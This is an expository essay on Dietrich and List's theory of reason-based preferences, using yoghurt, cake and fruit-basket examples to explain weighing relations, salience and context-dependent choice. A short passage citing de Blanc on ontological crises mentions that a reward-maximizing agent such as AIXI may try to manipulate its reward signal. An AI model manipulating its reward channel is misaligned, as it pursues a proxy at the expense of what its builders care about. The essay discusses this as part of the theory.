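# Reason-based preferences and the ranking of new options

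## Why a ranking of known options says nothing about new ones

Reason-based preferences are preferences that an agent forms from the properties of the things it ranks. For example, someone prefers one flat to another because it is quiet and close to work, and would prefer other flats for the same reasons. Franz Dietrich, a decision theorist, and Christian List, a philosopher and political theorist, developed this idea into a formal theory in a series of papers that they began around 2009. The theory belongs to decision theory, the study of how agents choose, or ought to choose, given what they want and believe. Most decision theorists start from an agent's ranking of its options. Dietrich and List ask where the ranking comes from. An answer would also help determine how an agent will rank, or should rank, something it has never come across.

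### Options, orders and world models

Ines, a shopper, is looking at three yoghurts in a supermarket fridge: a low-fat cherry, a low-fat plain and a full-fat vanilla. Each is an option, meaning anything an agent ranks or chooses between, and decision theorists usually call the set of options X. In *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List (2010) also allow options to be bundles of goods, policy platforms or entire possible worlds. They require only that the options be mutually exclusive and together cover the relevant possibilities.

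A preference order on X ranks the members of X. It is built from weak preference, written A ≽ B, which means that the agent finds A at least as good as B. If A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, the agent strictly prefers A, written A ≻ B. If both hold, the agent is indifferent. The order must be complete, so that A ≽ B or B ≽ A for any A and B in X, and transitive, so that A ≽ B and B ≽ C together imply A ≽ C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* surveys a long dispute over whether rational agents have to meet these conditions. The dispute doesn't matter here, because even a complete and transitive order on X does not rank options outside X. Suppose that Ines has such an order, cherry ≻ plain ≻ vanilla.

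A utility function turns an order into numbers. It assigns a real number to each option in X, in such a way that A gets a higher number than B exactly when A ≻ B. For Ines the numbers 3, 2 and 1 will do. So will 300, 2 and 1, because only the sequence of the numbers carries information. (The distances acquire a meaning once the agent also ranks lotteries over the options, which Ines has not done.)

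An agent needs a description of the world to list its options and predict what would happen if it chose one. This description, called the agent's world model or ontology, includes the states the world might be in and the things and features it contains. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, treats a goal as a utility function on the states of this model, which makes the goal's dependence on the model explicit. Ines's model includes yoghurts, with their flavours and fat contents. It does not distinguish a yoghurt with an even number of letters on its label from one with an odd number, and she would not care if it did.

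### The missing entry

Next week the shop adds a low-fat strawberry yoghurt. Ines's order doesn't rank it, because a preference relation is defined over a specified set of options and the strawberry is not in that set. Requiring the enlarged order to be complete and transitive doesn't determine where the strawberry goes. It could go above the cherry, level with it, between the cherry and the plain, level with the plain, and so on down to below the vanilla. Each of these seven places gives a complete and transitive order and leaves the ranking of the three old yoghurts unchanged. In general, n strictly ranked options leave 2n + 1 places for a new one (n + 1 gaps and n ties). A longer record of choices among old options therefore adds possible places for the new one without ruling any out.

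The utility function also has no value at "strawberry", and we cannot extend it as we might extend a curve through data points, because the distances between its values mean nothing.

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, explain how this limits prediction. An observer who has watched Ines shop and ascribed an order to her can forecast her choices in two kinds of situation. The first is a repeat of an earlier situation, with the same fridge and the same three yoghurts, though here the record of her choices would yield the same forecast without the order. The second is a new selection from old options. If Ines has taken cherry over plain and plain over vanilla, and one day the plain runs out, the observer can predict that she will take cherry over vanilla even if she has never faced that pair. The order gives no basis for predicting choices that involve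 options it does not rank. Dietrich and List compare choice theory unfavourably with astronomy, which uses past trajectories to predict eclipses that nobody has yet observed. They complain that choice theorists often treat the thing observed and the thing predicted as the same.

They credit the point about prediction to the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, whose argument goes somewhat further. Buchak (2009) reports it in *Decision Theory and Rationality*, a review of his book of the same name. Bermúdez considers the view that utility merely measures preference and that choice reveals preference with no gap between the two. On that view, an agent can still use decision theory to keep her preferences consistent. But the theory cannot restrict what she chooses in a novel situation, so a critic has no grounds to fault her choice and an observer can make only limited predictions. Bermúdez finds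 one reading of utility that does let a critic assess novel choices, on which utility measures how good the outcomes really are. How good the strawberry yoghurt is does not depend on whether Ines has come across it. But he argues that agents have access to what is good only through their own beliefs, so this kind of utility neither guides them nor explains what they do.

A defender of the standard theory has two replies, and both deserve some attention.

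One reply is to make X big enough from the start. If X contains every possible world, the strawberry yoghurt was in it all along, and Ines's ranking of yoghurts follows from her ranking of worlds and her beliefs about what each purchase would bring about. Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, describe this as the standard picture, in which fundamental preferences over worlds or full outcomes stay fixed and only the derived preferences over uncertain prospects change with new information. The reply is logically sound, but it requires a shopper who ranks more possibilities than anyone could survey. She must also have given every relevant outcome some probability in advance, as Dietrich and List object in their paper on the origin of preferences, so she cannot have been unaware of any of them. Nor does the reply help the observer, who has seen her choose from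 only a small part of X and still has to guess how she ranks the rest.

The reply also assumes that there is something to guess at. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps in a ranking that have exactly one resolution, which the agent could reach by reflection or observation, from gaps that can be filled in several ways, where it is undetermined how the agent will fill them. Ines may already have a settled attitude to the strawberry yoghurt that she need only consult, or she may make up her mind for the first time when she tastes it. Using an enormous X means assuming that she has a settled attitude to every option.

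The other reply comes from economics. Economists often describe an option as a list of quantities, such as two litres of milk and three loaves of bread. If the agent always prefers a larger basket to a smaller one of the same goods, an observer can rank baskets that nobody has ever offered her. If she also stays indifferent between two baskets when both grow in the same proportion, the observer can rank a great many baskets from a few observations. Dietrich and List acknowledge that economists extrapolate in this way. But this extrapolation relies on the structure inside the options and on an assumption about how the agent responds to it. It also covers only the goods already on the list. If a new kind of good is added, the agent's observed preferences don't determine how much milk it is worth to her.

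### Ranking by properties

Dietrich and List generalize the part of that reply that works. A new option can have familiar properties, where a property is a feature that an option has or lacks. The strawberry yoghurt is new to Ines, but she already knows the properties of being low-fat and being fruit-flavoured. If only those properties motivate her, the strawberry yoghurt offers her just what the cherry one does, so only one of its seven possible places in her ranking remains, level with the cherry. Dietrich and List propose that an agent ranks sets of properties, and that her ranking of options follows from this more basic ranking, which they call a weighing relation. Unlike Bermúdez's objective goodness, the properties that motivate Ines belong to her own psychology, so they can explain what she does. They also explain more than a bare ranking of options can. A person who says she became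 a teacher and not a banker "because I preferred it" tells us very little. She tells us more if she says that she saw teaching as a way to contribute to society and promote learning.

Others had parts of this idea earlier. Georg Henrik von Wright, in *The Logic of Preference* (1963), separated extrinsic preferences, which rest on reasons, from intrinsic ones, which do not. In economics, Lancaster's *A New Approach to Consumer Theory* (1976, reprinted from a 1966 paper) assumed that goods possess or give rise to characteristics in fixed proportions, and that consumers have preferences over those characteristics rather than the goods themselves. Philip Pettit argued in 1991 that desires have two sorts of object, prospects and properties. A person who wants her living room pink rather than grey is comparing two states of affairs, while a person who prefers pink to grey favours a property that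 many states of affairs could have. In psychology, Shafir, Simonson and Tversky proposed in 1993 that people who have to choose "often seek and construct reasons" to resolve the conflict and justify their choice. Dietrich and List add a distinction between which properties matter to the agent at a given moment and how the agent ranks sets of properties. These can change independently, but in their model only the first does.

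### Four ways of being new

How much all this helps depends on what is new about the new option.

The strawberry yoghurt is a new option, but Ines already ranks its bundle, the set of its relevant properties. Dietrich and List give a similar example: a person who perceives a caffè latte and an Australian flat white as the same thing will be indifferent between them, so she has no trouble ranking flat whites when a café adds them to its menu. The difficulty is for the observer, who has to know which properties matter to the person choosing. If Ines dislikes strawberries in particular, "fruit-flavoured" was the wrong description of what she liked about the cherry yoghurt, and the prediction fails.

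Suppose the shop now stocks a full-fat cherry yoghurt. Ines knows full-fat yoghurts and fruit-flavoured ones, but she has never had one that is both, so this is a new combination of familiar properties. Her choices show that she likes fruit in a low-fat yoghurt, but not whether fruit makes up for fat. Fruit may improve a thin yoghurt for her and spoil a creamy one. The evidence about her ranking of bundles therefore has the same gap as her ranking of options.

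A new option is harder to rank when it has a property that Ines has never considered. Suppose she reads on a lid that the yoghurt comes from sustainable production, which she had never thought about. On the simplest account of motivation that Dietrich and List consider, a feature can motivate an agent only if the agent distinguishes cases where it is present from cases where it is absent. In their example, if we don't distinguish worlds with an even number of grains of sand from worlds with an odd number, the number's being even cannot be a reason for anything we choose. On this account, sustainability could play no part in Ines's preferences before she read the lid. Now it may, and choices she made without considering it are poor evidence of how much it will matter to her. Her existing ranking may also have to change, because the old cherry yoghurt either has the property or lacks it.

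In all these cases, the properties that Ines already valued remain in her world model. The hardest case is a change of world model that redescribes one of these properties or leaves it out. Suppose she studies nutrition and comes to think in terms of several types of fatty acid instead of fat. She can recover "low-fat" by adding up the types, though she may begin to wonder whether the total was ever what she cared about. Suppose she had also always favoured "natural" yoghurts, and the chemistry she learns describes compounds and processes but makes no distinction that corresponds to "natural". She then can't recover that property by adding up others.

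De Blanc gives a starker example. An agent schooled in classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not fundamental and may not appear at all. Its utility function was defined in terms of atoms, so it is no longer clear how the agent should evaluate any state of the world described by the new model. De Blanc calls this problem an ontological crisis.

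An agent can avoid the crisis if its values concern only its own inputs, which stay the same when its model changes. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical design for a universal agent, works this way because it always tries to maximize the values in its reward channel. De Blanc finds this solution unsatisfactory because an agent's builders care about what it does to its surroundings, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that, which the agent may try to manipulate. He instead looks for a way to map the states of the new model onto those of the old, and he observes that humans face such crises too.

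Ines can place the strawberry yoghurt by a simple rule: find its properties, and put it where she ranks that bundle of properties. The rule works only if she already ranks the bundle, already recognizes its properties, and still has those properties in her world model. The full-fat cherry, the lid and the chemistry course each violate one of these conditions. Can a single rule still cover all four cases, or does each need an assumption that no ranking of properties supplies by itself?

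## How preferences are derived from properties

Ines's rule for placing the strawberry yoghurt treats the properties that matter to her as given. But people come to care about different properties over time. Someone who has had gallstones may start to care whether food is healthy and stop caring whether it tastes rich. Dietrich and List therefore let the relevant properties vary and keep only the ranking of bundles fixed. They present the model in *Where do preferences come from?* and, with propositions in place of properties, in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*.

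### The formula

The model has a set X of options and a set of properties. Dietrich and List distinguish a property from the set of options that have it, because different properties can belong to exactly the same options. For example, the candidates aged fifty or over in an election may be exactly those with at least twenty-five years in politics, but a voter may care about their experience and not their age.

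At any time, only some properties help form the agent's preferences. These are the motivationally salient properties, or salient properties for short, and together they make up the agent's motivational state, M. M describes the agent and not any single option, so it may contain properties that no single option has all of. For example, a buyer can want a car to be cheap and fast even if no cheap car is fast.

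The salient bundle of an option x, written M(x), contains the properties in M that x has. If Ines cares about fat and fruit, M is {low-fat, fruit-flavoured}. The low-fat cherry yoghurt's salient bundle then contains both properties, the low-fat plain yoghurt's contains only low-fat, and the full-fat vanilla yoghurt's is empty (∅).

Because an agent's preferences may differ from one motivational state to another, the model assigns her a family of preference orders, one for each state that is psychologically possible for her. She has only one of these orders at a time. The rest, which she need not be aware of, describe how she would rank the options if different properties were salient.

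The weighing relation, written ≥, ranks bundles and stays the same in every state. An agent's preferences are property-based if a single weighing relation generates the whole family by this rule:

x ≽ y in state M if and only if M(x) ≥ M(y).

The agent weakly prefers x to y exactly when the weighing relation ranks x's salient bundle at least as high as y's. The rule doesn't assume that having more properties is better. For example, if "poisonous" is salient, most people rank the empty bundle ∅ above {poisonous}.

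### Four orders from one ranking

Dietrich and List illustrate the rule with four cakes. One is sweet and healthy, one is healthy but not sweet, one is sweet but unhealthy, and one is neither sweet nor healthy. Only sweetness and health can become salient, and they can do so in any combination, which gives four motivational states. Suppose the agent's weighing relation is {sweet, healthy} > {healthy} > {sweet} > ∅, where > means "ranks strictly above". The rule then yields these preferences, with ~ for indifference:

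| Salient properties | Preference order |
|---|---|
| sweet and healthy | sweet healthy ≻ unsweet healthy ≻ sweet unhealthy ≻ unsweet unhealthy |
| sweet only | sweet healthy ~ sweet unhealthy ≻ unsweet healthy ~ unsweet unhealthy |
| healthy only | sweet healthy ~ unsweet healthy ≻ sweet unhealthy ~ unsweet unhealthy |
| none | all four tie |

When both properties are salient, the agent prefers the unsweet healthy cake to the sweet unhealthy one, because {healthy} ranks above {sweet}. If health stops being salient, the healthy cake's bundle becomes ∅ while the sweet cake's is still {sweet}. Her preference then reverses, even though her weighing relation has not changed and she has learned nothing new about either cake.

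Requiring a single ranking of bundles rules out almost all families of preference orders. If ties are allowed, there are 75 complete and transitive orders of four cakes, so there are 75⁴, or more than 31 million, ways to assign one order to each of the four states. Only 75 of these families are property-based, one for each way of ordering the four bundles.

### Two axioms

An agent's preference orders in different states might be unrelated, in which case no single weighing relation would generate them all. Dietrich and List identify two conditions under which such a relation exists.

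The equal-properties axiom requires the agent to be indifferent between options that have the same salient properties. The unsatisfied-additions axiom requires the agent's preference between two options to stay the same when further properties become salient, if neither option has any of those properties. For example, a diner may begin to care whether dinner comes with Bordeaux, but this should not affect how she ranks two dinners without wine. The axiom does not constrain preferences between options if either has an added property.

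The representation theorem states that, given an assumption about which motivational states are possible, a family of preference orders satisfies both axioms if and only if it is property-based. Property-based preferences satisfy the axioms because options with the same salient bundle must tie, and adding salient properties that neither option has leaves both bundles unchanged.

Recovering a weighing relation from the preferences is harder. The natural definition is that bundle S ranks at least as high as bundle T if, in some state, the agent weakly prefers an option with salient bundle S to an option with salient bundle T. However, several pairs of options may have these bundles in several states, and the definition works only if the agent's preference is the same in every case.

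In the cake example, {healthy} can be compared with ∅ in more than one way. The two unsweet cakes have these bundles when both properties are salient, and the two sweet cakes have them when only health is salient. Suppose the agent prefers the healthy unsweet cake to the unhealthy unsweet one when both properties are salient. The two states differ only in whether sweetness is salient, and neither cake is sweet, so by the unsatisfied-additions axiom she must still prefer it when only health is salient. In that state, the equal-properties axiom makes her indifferent between the two healthy cakes and between the two unhealthy ones. By transitivity, she also prefers the healthy sweet cake to the unhealthy sweet one.

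The general proof takes two states, M and M′, and moves both comparisons to their intersection, the set of properties that are salient in both. Because S and T lie entirely within the intersection, the move removes only properties that the options being compared lack. This step requires the intersection to be a possible state, so the theorem assumes that if M and M′ are possible motivational states, then so is M ∩ M′.

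Dietrich and List give a counterexample to show that the theorem fails without this condition. Retold with yoghurts, it has three options: a low-fat fruit yoghurt, an organic fruit yoghurt, and one that is not fruity, low-fat or organic. Ines can think about fruit and fat, about fruit and organic farming, or about all three, but never about fruit alone.

- With fruit and fat salient, she likes the organic fruit yoghurt best and is indifferent between the other two. Its salient bundle is just {fruity}, so {fruity} must rank above ∅.
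- With fruit and organic farming salient, she likes the low-fat fruit yoghurt least and is indifferent between the other two. Now this is the yoghurt whose bundle is just {fruity}, so ∅ must rank above {fruity}.
- With all three salient, she is indifferent between all the yoghurts.

Ines's preferences satisfy both axioms, but no weighing relation can represent them because it would have to rank {fruity} both above and below ∅. The equal-properties axiom doesn't apply, since no two yoghurts have the same bundle in any state. The unsatisfied-additions axiom requires only that two ties persist when the third property becomes salient, and they do. If fruit could be the only salient property, the axioms would require both of her conflicting preferences to hold in that state, which is impossible.

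The assumption still allows for many kinds of psychology. Some properties may always be salient. Others may crowd each other out. For example, a payment may make people lose sight of the good they are doing, an effect Dietrich and List associate with Richard Titmuss's comparison of unpaid blood donors in Britain with paid donors in the United States. But if an agent can care only about money at some times and only about charity at others, she must also be able to care about neither.

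### How far preferences fix the ranking of bundles

Different weighing relations can generate the same preferences, and they do so exactly when they agree on every pair of bundles that two options have in the same state. All four cake bundles occur together when sweetness and health are both salient, so the agent's preferences completely determine how she ranks these bundles.

Ines's preferences among her original three yoghurts determine less. When fat and fruit are salient, none of the three has the bundle {fruit-flavoured}, which belongs to the full-fat cherry yoghurt that the shop has yet to stock. Her preferences in other states help a little. If she would prefer the low-fat cherry to the low-fat plain when only fruit is salient, then {fruit-flavoured} ranks above ∅. If her weighing relation also stays the same when the new yoghurt arrives, she will prefer the full-fat cherry to the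 full-fat vanilla, which rules out two of the new yoghurt's seven possible places in her ranking. But no state reveals how she ranks it against the low-fat plain, because that requires comparing {fruit-flavoured} with {low-fat}.

In *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, Dietrich and List remark that such undetermined pairs don't really matter for the agent's rational choices. This is correct while X is fixed, but these are the pairs an observer needs once X can grow.

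### Can the axioms fail?

Dietrich and List consider an apparent counterexample to the unsatisfied-additions axiom. A man prefers McDonald's to an organic vegan restaurant, and neither serves wine. Then it becomes salient to him whether dinner comes with Bordeaux. This puts him in a more sophisticated frame of mind about food, and he now prefers the vegan restaurant. They reply that the example leaves out another property that has become salient, "the food is sophisticated", which the vegan restaurant has.

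The reply is plausible in this case, but a defender could answer any counterexample by adding a property to the list. In *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, which presents an earlier version of the theory, Dietrich and List (2011) distinguish two ways to read such axioms. On a substantive reading, we learn independently from psychology which features are salient, and the axioms are claims about people that observation could refute. On a formal reading, the axioms are conditions for having listed the salient features correctly. If someone isn't indifferent between two options that agree on every listed feature, the list must be incomplete. The Bordeaux reply can rely on the formal reading, unless there is an independent sign that the man has started to care about sophistication.

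Even on the formal reading, the model becomes testable once it includes a hypothesis about the agent. For example, if at most three properties are ever salient at once, they allow at most 2³ = 8 different bundles, so the agent can never distinguish more than eight levels of preference. Dietrich and List show that suitably restricting the possible states, their connection with the agent's circumstances, or the weighing relation is enough by itself to give the theory empirical content. A critic can fairly reply that this content comes as much from the added hypothesis as from the axioms, though Dietrich and List point out that scientists in other fields also test their theories together with auxiliary assumptions.

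### What makes a property salient

The formalism takes salience as given. Dietrich and List sketch three accounts of it and don't commit themselves to any.

The simplest account of what makes a property salient is the conceptualization account, which underlies the grains of sand example. On this account, drawing the distinction is enough. They suspect that drawing it is necessary but not sufficient. A policy maker may know which of two foreign policies leads to war and be unmoved because she doesn't grasp what a war involves. On the qualitative-understanding account, war becomes salient to her only when she does grasp this. A vivid report from someone who lived through a war might give her that understanding without changing her view of where each policy leads. The attention account instead requires that the agent focus on the property or use it as a criterion in forming her preferences.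 This account fits the fact that people can't attend to everything at once, and it is consistent with the policy maker deciding, after reflection, to give some considerations more attention than others.

The choice between these accounts affects how strong the equal-properties axiom is. If salience is conceptualization or attention, the axiom is true almost by definition, since an agent can hardly base a preference on a difference that she doesn't conceptualize or attend to. If salience requires qualitative understanding, the axiom is a substantive psychological hypothesis. It implies that a policy maker with no feeling for what war is like will be indifferent between two policies that differ only in whether they lead to war. This seems too strong, since she might prefer to avoid war simply because people she trusts have told her that it is terrible.

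In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, a post on his philosophy blog, Schwarz objects that the theory contains no informative account of salience. Suppose you prefer coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste, and the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. We could claim that the colour of the cup is the only property salient to you and still predict your preference correctly. The two explanations predict different preferences only when further options are added, such as tea in a red cup.

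Schwarz suggests that Dietrich and List could define a property as salient if and only if it is a reason for the agent's preferences. This excludes the colour of the cup, but then the theory can't also use salience to explain what a reason is. The definition also leaves the role of attention unclear, although Dietrich and List appeal to shifts in attention to explain why people's preferences change.

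His other objection is that the theory covers only one kind of reason. Rain is a good reason to carry an umbrella. But it is raining whether or not you carry one, and you don't care about rain for its own sake. You prefer carrying the umbrella because it keeps you warm and dry. Warmth is the kind of property that belongs in a salient bundle, while the rain is evidence that the umbrella will keep you warm. Ines's weighing relation could likewise describe what she wants from a yoghurt, but she would still need beliefs about which yoghurt provides it.

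### Motivating and normative reasons

A property can motivate someone without being a good reason for anything. Dietrich and List call a consideration a motivating reason if it may affect the preferences the agent actually has, and a normative reason if it may affect the preferences she ought to have. The danger of reckless driving is a normative reason against it even for a driver who doesn't care.

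The same rule also yields the preferences an agent ought to have if we replace M with the set N of her normative reasons and use a weighing relation that meets the relevant normative standards. The theory doesn't specify which reasons belong in N or how to weigh them, which are questions for ethics or an account of prudence.

Preferences can therefore go wrong in two ways. A politician may favour invading an oil-producing country because it would make oil cheap, which explains his preference but doesn't justify it on any mainstream theory of just war. Another politician may consider all the right things but give too little weight to the casualties. Someone may also form a justifiable preference for bad reasons and later claim to have had the good ones.

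Dietrich and List use the same distinction to analyse disagreement. If two people still disagree after sharing all their information, they may be attending to different properties or weighing the same properties differently. Deliberation can help if they attend to different properties, because one can point out a property the other has overlooked. Dietrich and List leave open whether deliberation can also change a weighing relation. The model therefore assumes that the weighing relation is stable, and the theorem does not prove it. The theorem shows that one relation can represent all of an agent's possible preference orders, and it would apply equally to a different agent, or to the same person after a conversion, with another relation.

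### Judgement or disposition

The weighing relation also has two readings. On the dispositional reading, S ≥ T means the agent is disposed to weakly prefer an option whose salient bundle is S to one whose salient bundle is T. On the cognitivist reading, it means she judges S to be at least as good as T, and that judgements of this kind underlie her preferences. On either reading, she may be unable to report the ranking.

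According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most philosophers and decision theorists regard a preference as a kind of judgement that explains the agent's dispositions to choose. Many economists instead treat preferences as merely representing choices or dispositions to choose. On the economists' view, a ranking has no gaps as long as the agent must always choose something. If preferences are judgements, a ranking can have gaps because the agent may not have judged how some options compare.

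The same goes for bundles. Under the cognitivist reading, Ines can judge how good a yoghurt with fruit but without low fat would be before any shop sells one, but she may also have no view. Under the dispositional reading, the corresponding fact is what she would prefer if she faced the choice. That may be just as hard for an observer to discover, but it doesn't depend on her having thought about it.

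### Fixed preferences over perceived options

Dietrich and List offer a version of the theory in which fundamental preferences stay fixed, since many economists will resist the idea that they change. This version distinguishes objective options, as a modeller describes them, from subjective options, as the agent perceives them, so it has two ontologies instead of standard theory's one. In each context, a perception function p assigns to every objective option x a subjective option p(x). The agent's preferences over subjective options are fixed, and in any context she prefers x to y exactly when she prefers p(x) to p(y).

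If we let p(x) be the salient bundle M(x), this becomes the original rule, with the weighing relation serving as a fixed preference relation. The property-based theory is a special case because it allows the agent to overlook an option's properties but not to perceive properties the option lacks. A perception function in general could assign the same subjective option to a full-fat yoghurt as to a low-fat one because the agent misreads the label.

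A game shows how much can depend on perception alone. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Both receive 2 if they both cooperate, and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 3 and the other player nothing. Dietrich and List suppose that every player ranks perceived outcomes by adding up the payoffs that appear in them.

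A self-interested player perceives only her own payoff. Defecting gets her 3 instead of 2 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects, so she defects in either case. An other-regarding player perceives both payoffs. For her, cooperating makes the total 4 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 3 instead of 2 if the other defects, so she always cooperates. The two players perceive different outcomes, although their fixed preferences over perceived outcomes are the same.

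Dietrich and List think the choice between the two versions is partly a matter of taste. Both versions give the same preferences over objective options, but they describe the agent's mind differently, and psychological evidence may eventually favour one of them.

### Why not explain every change by new information?

The standard picture treats an agent's fundamental preferences as fixed. Its defenders can try to explain every change of preference by treating each option as a lottery over more specific possible outcomes, so that an agent whose preference changes has learned something about which outcomes are likely. Dietrich and List accept that some changes of preference work like this but argue that others don't.

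Some of Dietrich and List's examples concern people whose outlook changes. A capitalist businessman survives a plane crash and devotes his life to charity. A man with racist preferences befriends a neighbour of another background and gives up his racism. It is hard to believe that either man changed only because he learned new facts, though the second surely learned some. The example of large cars better separates a change in outlook from a change in information. Many buyers lost interest in SUVs when climate change became a political issue. Dietrich and List note that everyone had always known SUVs used a lot of petrol, and the cars were as convenient as before. Fuel had also become more expensive. They presume that some change in preference would remain after allowing for this, but they give no figures.

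They also raise formal objections to the informational account. It requires that the agent was never unaware of a relevant outcome, and it has trouble explaining why people bind themselves in advance. A man fighting an alcohol addiction stays out of a bar because he expects that, once inside, the tempting properties of wine will become salient and he will want to drink. If he ranked complete courses of events the same way inside the bar as outside, he would have no such change of preference to guard against.

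Another objection is that people's preferences switch back and forth with their surroundings, whereas Bayesian learning (updating probabilities by Bayes's rule) only narrows the set of outcomes that the agent considers possible. This objection needs qualifying, because evidence can raise the probability of an outcome one day and lower it the next, so a Bayesian agent can change her preference and later change it back. But she needs new evidence each time, while the man at the door of the bar can change his preference on his way in or out without learning anything.

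A defender of fixed values can still build the surroundings into the outcomes, so that wine in a bar and wine at home count as different things with different values. But then, as Dietrich and List object, the agent again has implausibly many possibilities to rank. Their own theory partly shares this problem, because twenty properties can form over a million bundles and the weighing relation may have to rank most of them. However, the theory does not require the agent to assign probabilities to all the bundles in advance, and if the relation is only a disposition, she need not have considered each one. A simple rule for weighing properties could generate the whole ranking.

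The theory also allows for learning. Dietrich and List extend it to uncertain prospects with a weighing function W, which assigns a number to each bundle. In state M, the utility of an option x is W(M(x)), and the agent ranks prospects by their expected utility. This extension requires slightly stronger axioms and, for every bundle that some option could have, an option with exactly those properties. If Ines is unsure whether an unlabelled yoghurt is low-fat, reading the ingredients changes her probabilities and may change her preference. If she stops caring about fat, her utilities change but her probabilities stay the same. Standard decision theory is the special case in which M never changes and contains enough properties for any two options to differ in utility.

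## Predicting choices among options not seen before

We can derive Ines's preferences from the weighing relation once we know which properties are salient for her. A shopkeeper who wants to predict what she will buy next week doesn't know this, because he sees only the fridge, the shop around it and what she takes. In *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, Dietrich and List adapt their theory to his position by starting from the agent's choices instead of her preferences and making the salient properties depend on the situation in which she chooses.

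### Choices that depend on the situation

A choice context, K, is a situation in which an agent has to choose from a set of feasible options. It may also include whether the agent is drunk and features of the surroundings, such as background music. A choice function, C, assigns to each context the options that the agent chooses there. C(K) usually contains one option, and if it contains more, they are tied.

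In classical theory, a preference order explains a choice function if the agent always chooses the feasible options that the order ranks highest. Some sensible choice functions can't be explained this way. The economist Amartya Sen described a dinner guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake out of politeness. He takes the medium slice when offered a large, a medium and a small one, but takes the small slice when offered only the medium and the small. No order can explain both choices, because it would have to rank medium above small and small above medium. Dietrich and List give another example, a professor who votes for a university reform if the dean and president have followed the proper procedures, and against the same reform if they haven't.

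The guest and the professor both have reasons that concern the situation as well as the option. Dietrich and List accommodate such reasons by treating a property as a feature of a pair (x, K), an option in a context. They distinguish three kinds:

- An option property depends only on the option. If x has it in one context, x has it in every context. "Low-fat" is an example.
- A context property depends only on the context, so in a given context either every option has it or none does. "The fridge contains premium brands" is an example.
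- A relational property depends on both. A yoghurt may be the cheapest on display in one shop and not in another.

The salience function M assigns to each context K the set M(K) of properties that are salient for the agent in that context. An invariance constraint requires that if two contexts have the same context properties, the same properties are salient in both. Because of this constraint, the shopkeeper must explain a change in Ines's behaviour by pointing to a difference between the two situations, and can't just suppose that she happened to care about something else that day.

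A salience function and a weighing relation together form a reasons structure. The agent perceives option x in context K as the bundle x_K, which contains the properties in M(K) that x has in K. She chooses x exactly when

x_K ≥ y_K for every feasible option y.

The weighing relation ≥ is still the same everywhere, but Dietrich and List no longer require it to be complete or transitive, which affects some of the predictions below.

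Dietrich and List object to keeping the classical theory and defining each option as the bundle that the agent perceives, because the shopkeeper doesn't know these bundles in advance. He can describe the yoghurts in the fridge, but part of his task is to find out how Ines perceives them. The same yoghurt may also correspond to different bundles on different days, because other properties have become salient or it is no longer the cheapest.

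### Four guests and a basket of fruit

Dietrich and List illustrate the framework with guests choosing from a fruit basket. The basket may hold apples, bananas, chocolate-covered pears and other fruit, each in up to three sizes. A guest's choice might depend on the option properties "big", "medium" and "small", the context property "chocolate-offering" (the basket contains a chocolate-covered fruit), and the relational property "polite" (the fruit is not the last of its kind in the basket).

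Bonnie always takes one of the largest fruits. Only size is salient for her, and she ranks {big} > {medium} > {small}.

Pauline won't take the last fruit of a kind if she can avoid it, and otherwise takes the largest she can. Size and politeness are always salient for her, and her weighing relation is {big, polite} > {medium, polite} > {small, polite} > {big} > {medium} > {small}.

Coco doesn't mind which fruit he gets unless there is chocolate in the basket. Its smell makes him hungry, and he then takes one of the largest fruits. Nothing is salient for him without chocolate, so he perceives every fruit as the empty bundle. With chocolate, size is salient and he ranks the sizes as Bonnie does.

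William has the same weighing relation as Pauline, and the same properties are salient for him when there is no chocolate. When he smells chocolate, he loses his inhibitions, "polite" stops being salient, and he chooses as Bonnie would.

Two baskets are enough to tell all four guests apart:

| Guest | Two small apples and a big banana | The same, plus a small chocolate-covered pear |
|---|---|---|
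| Bonnie | banana | banana |
| Pauline | an apple | an apple |
| Coco | any fruit | banana |
| William | an apple | banana |

The guests' choices can depend on the context in two ways. In context-variance, the set of salient properties changes from one context to another, as it does for Coco and William. In context-relatedness, the salient properties include relational or context properties, as they do for Pauline and William. Bonnie's choices show neither, and classical theory can describe them easily.

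Dietrich and List suggest that context-variance often lies behind lapses of rationality, and context-relatedness behind more sophisticated conduct. Framing effects are an example of context-variance. People may choose differently between the same two public-health programmes depending on whether the descriptions give lives saved or lives lost. On this account, the wording changes which properties are salient. "80% fat-free" and "20% fat", for example, can be two different properties of the same foods. A person who never breaks a rule if he can help it illustrates context-relatedness. "Permissible" is always salient for him, and he ranks every bundle that contains it above every bundle that doesn't. In *What Matters and How it Matters*, Dietrich and List (2017) later used the same two components to represent a large class of moral theories, by specifying which properties matter in each context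 and how they matter.

Schwarz sees less novelty in the theory, calling it "a rebranded version of multi-attribute utility theory", the standard method of evaluating options by their attributes, with the added flexibility that the relevant attributes can change. He doubts that menu-dependent choices require this flexibility. Pauline's case supports this doubt, since her choices depend on the rest of the basket even though the same properties are always salient for her. William's choices fit a changing salience function more naturally, although other reasons structures can also produce them.

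### When choices have a reason-based explanation

Any such explanation starts from a list of potentially relevant properties. The list is itself a hypothesis, because it implies that no property outside it makes a difference to the agent's choices. An option's full bundle in a context contains every property on the list that it has there, salient or not. Dietrich and List prove that, relative to a given list, some reasons structure explains a choice function if and only if the choice function meets two conditions:

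- If two feasible options have the same full bundle, the agent chooses both or neither.
- Suppose that a context offers an option with full bundle S. Suppose also that, for each full bundle T on offer there, the agent somewhere chooses an option with bundle S when one with bundle T is available. Then she chooses an option with bundle S in this context too.

If the list contains only the three sizes, Pauline violates the first of these conditions. When offered two small apples and a small banana, she will take either apple but not the banana, although all three have the same full bundle, {small}. Adding "polite" to the list removes the violation.

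The other condition adapts a classical requirement from options to bundles. It restricts less than it may seem to, because full bundles include context properties. If one basket offers chocolate and another doesn't, they share no full bundle, so William can choose greedily from the first and with restraint from the second without violating the condition.

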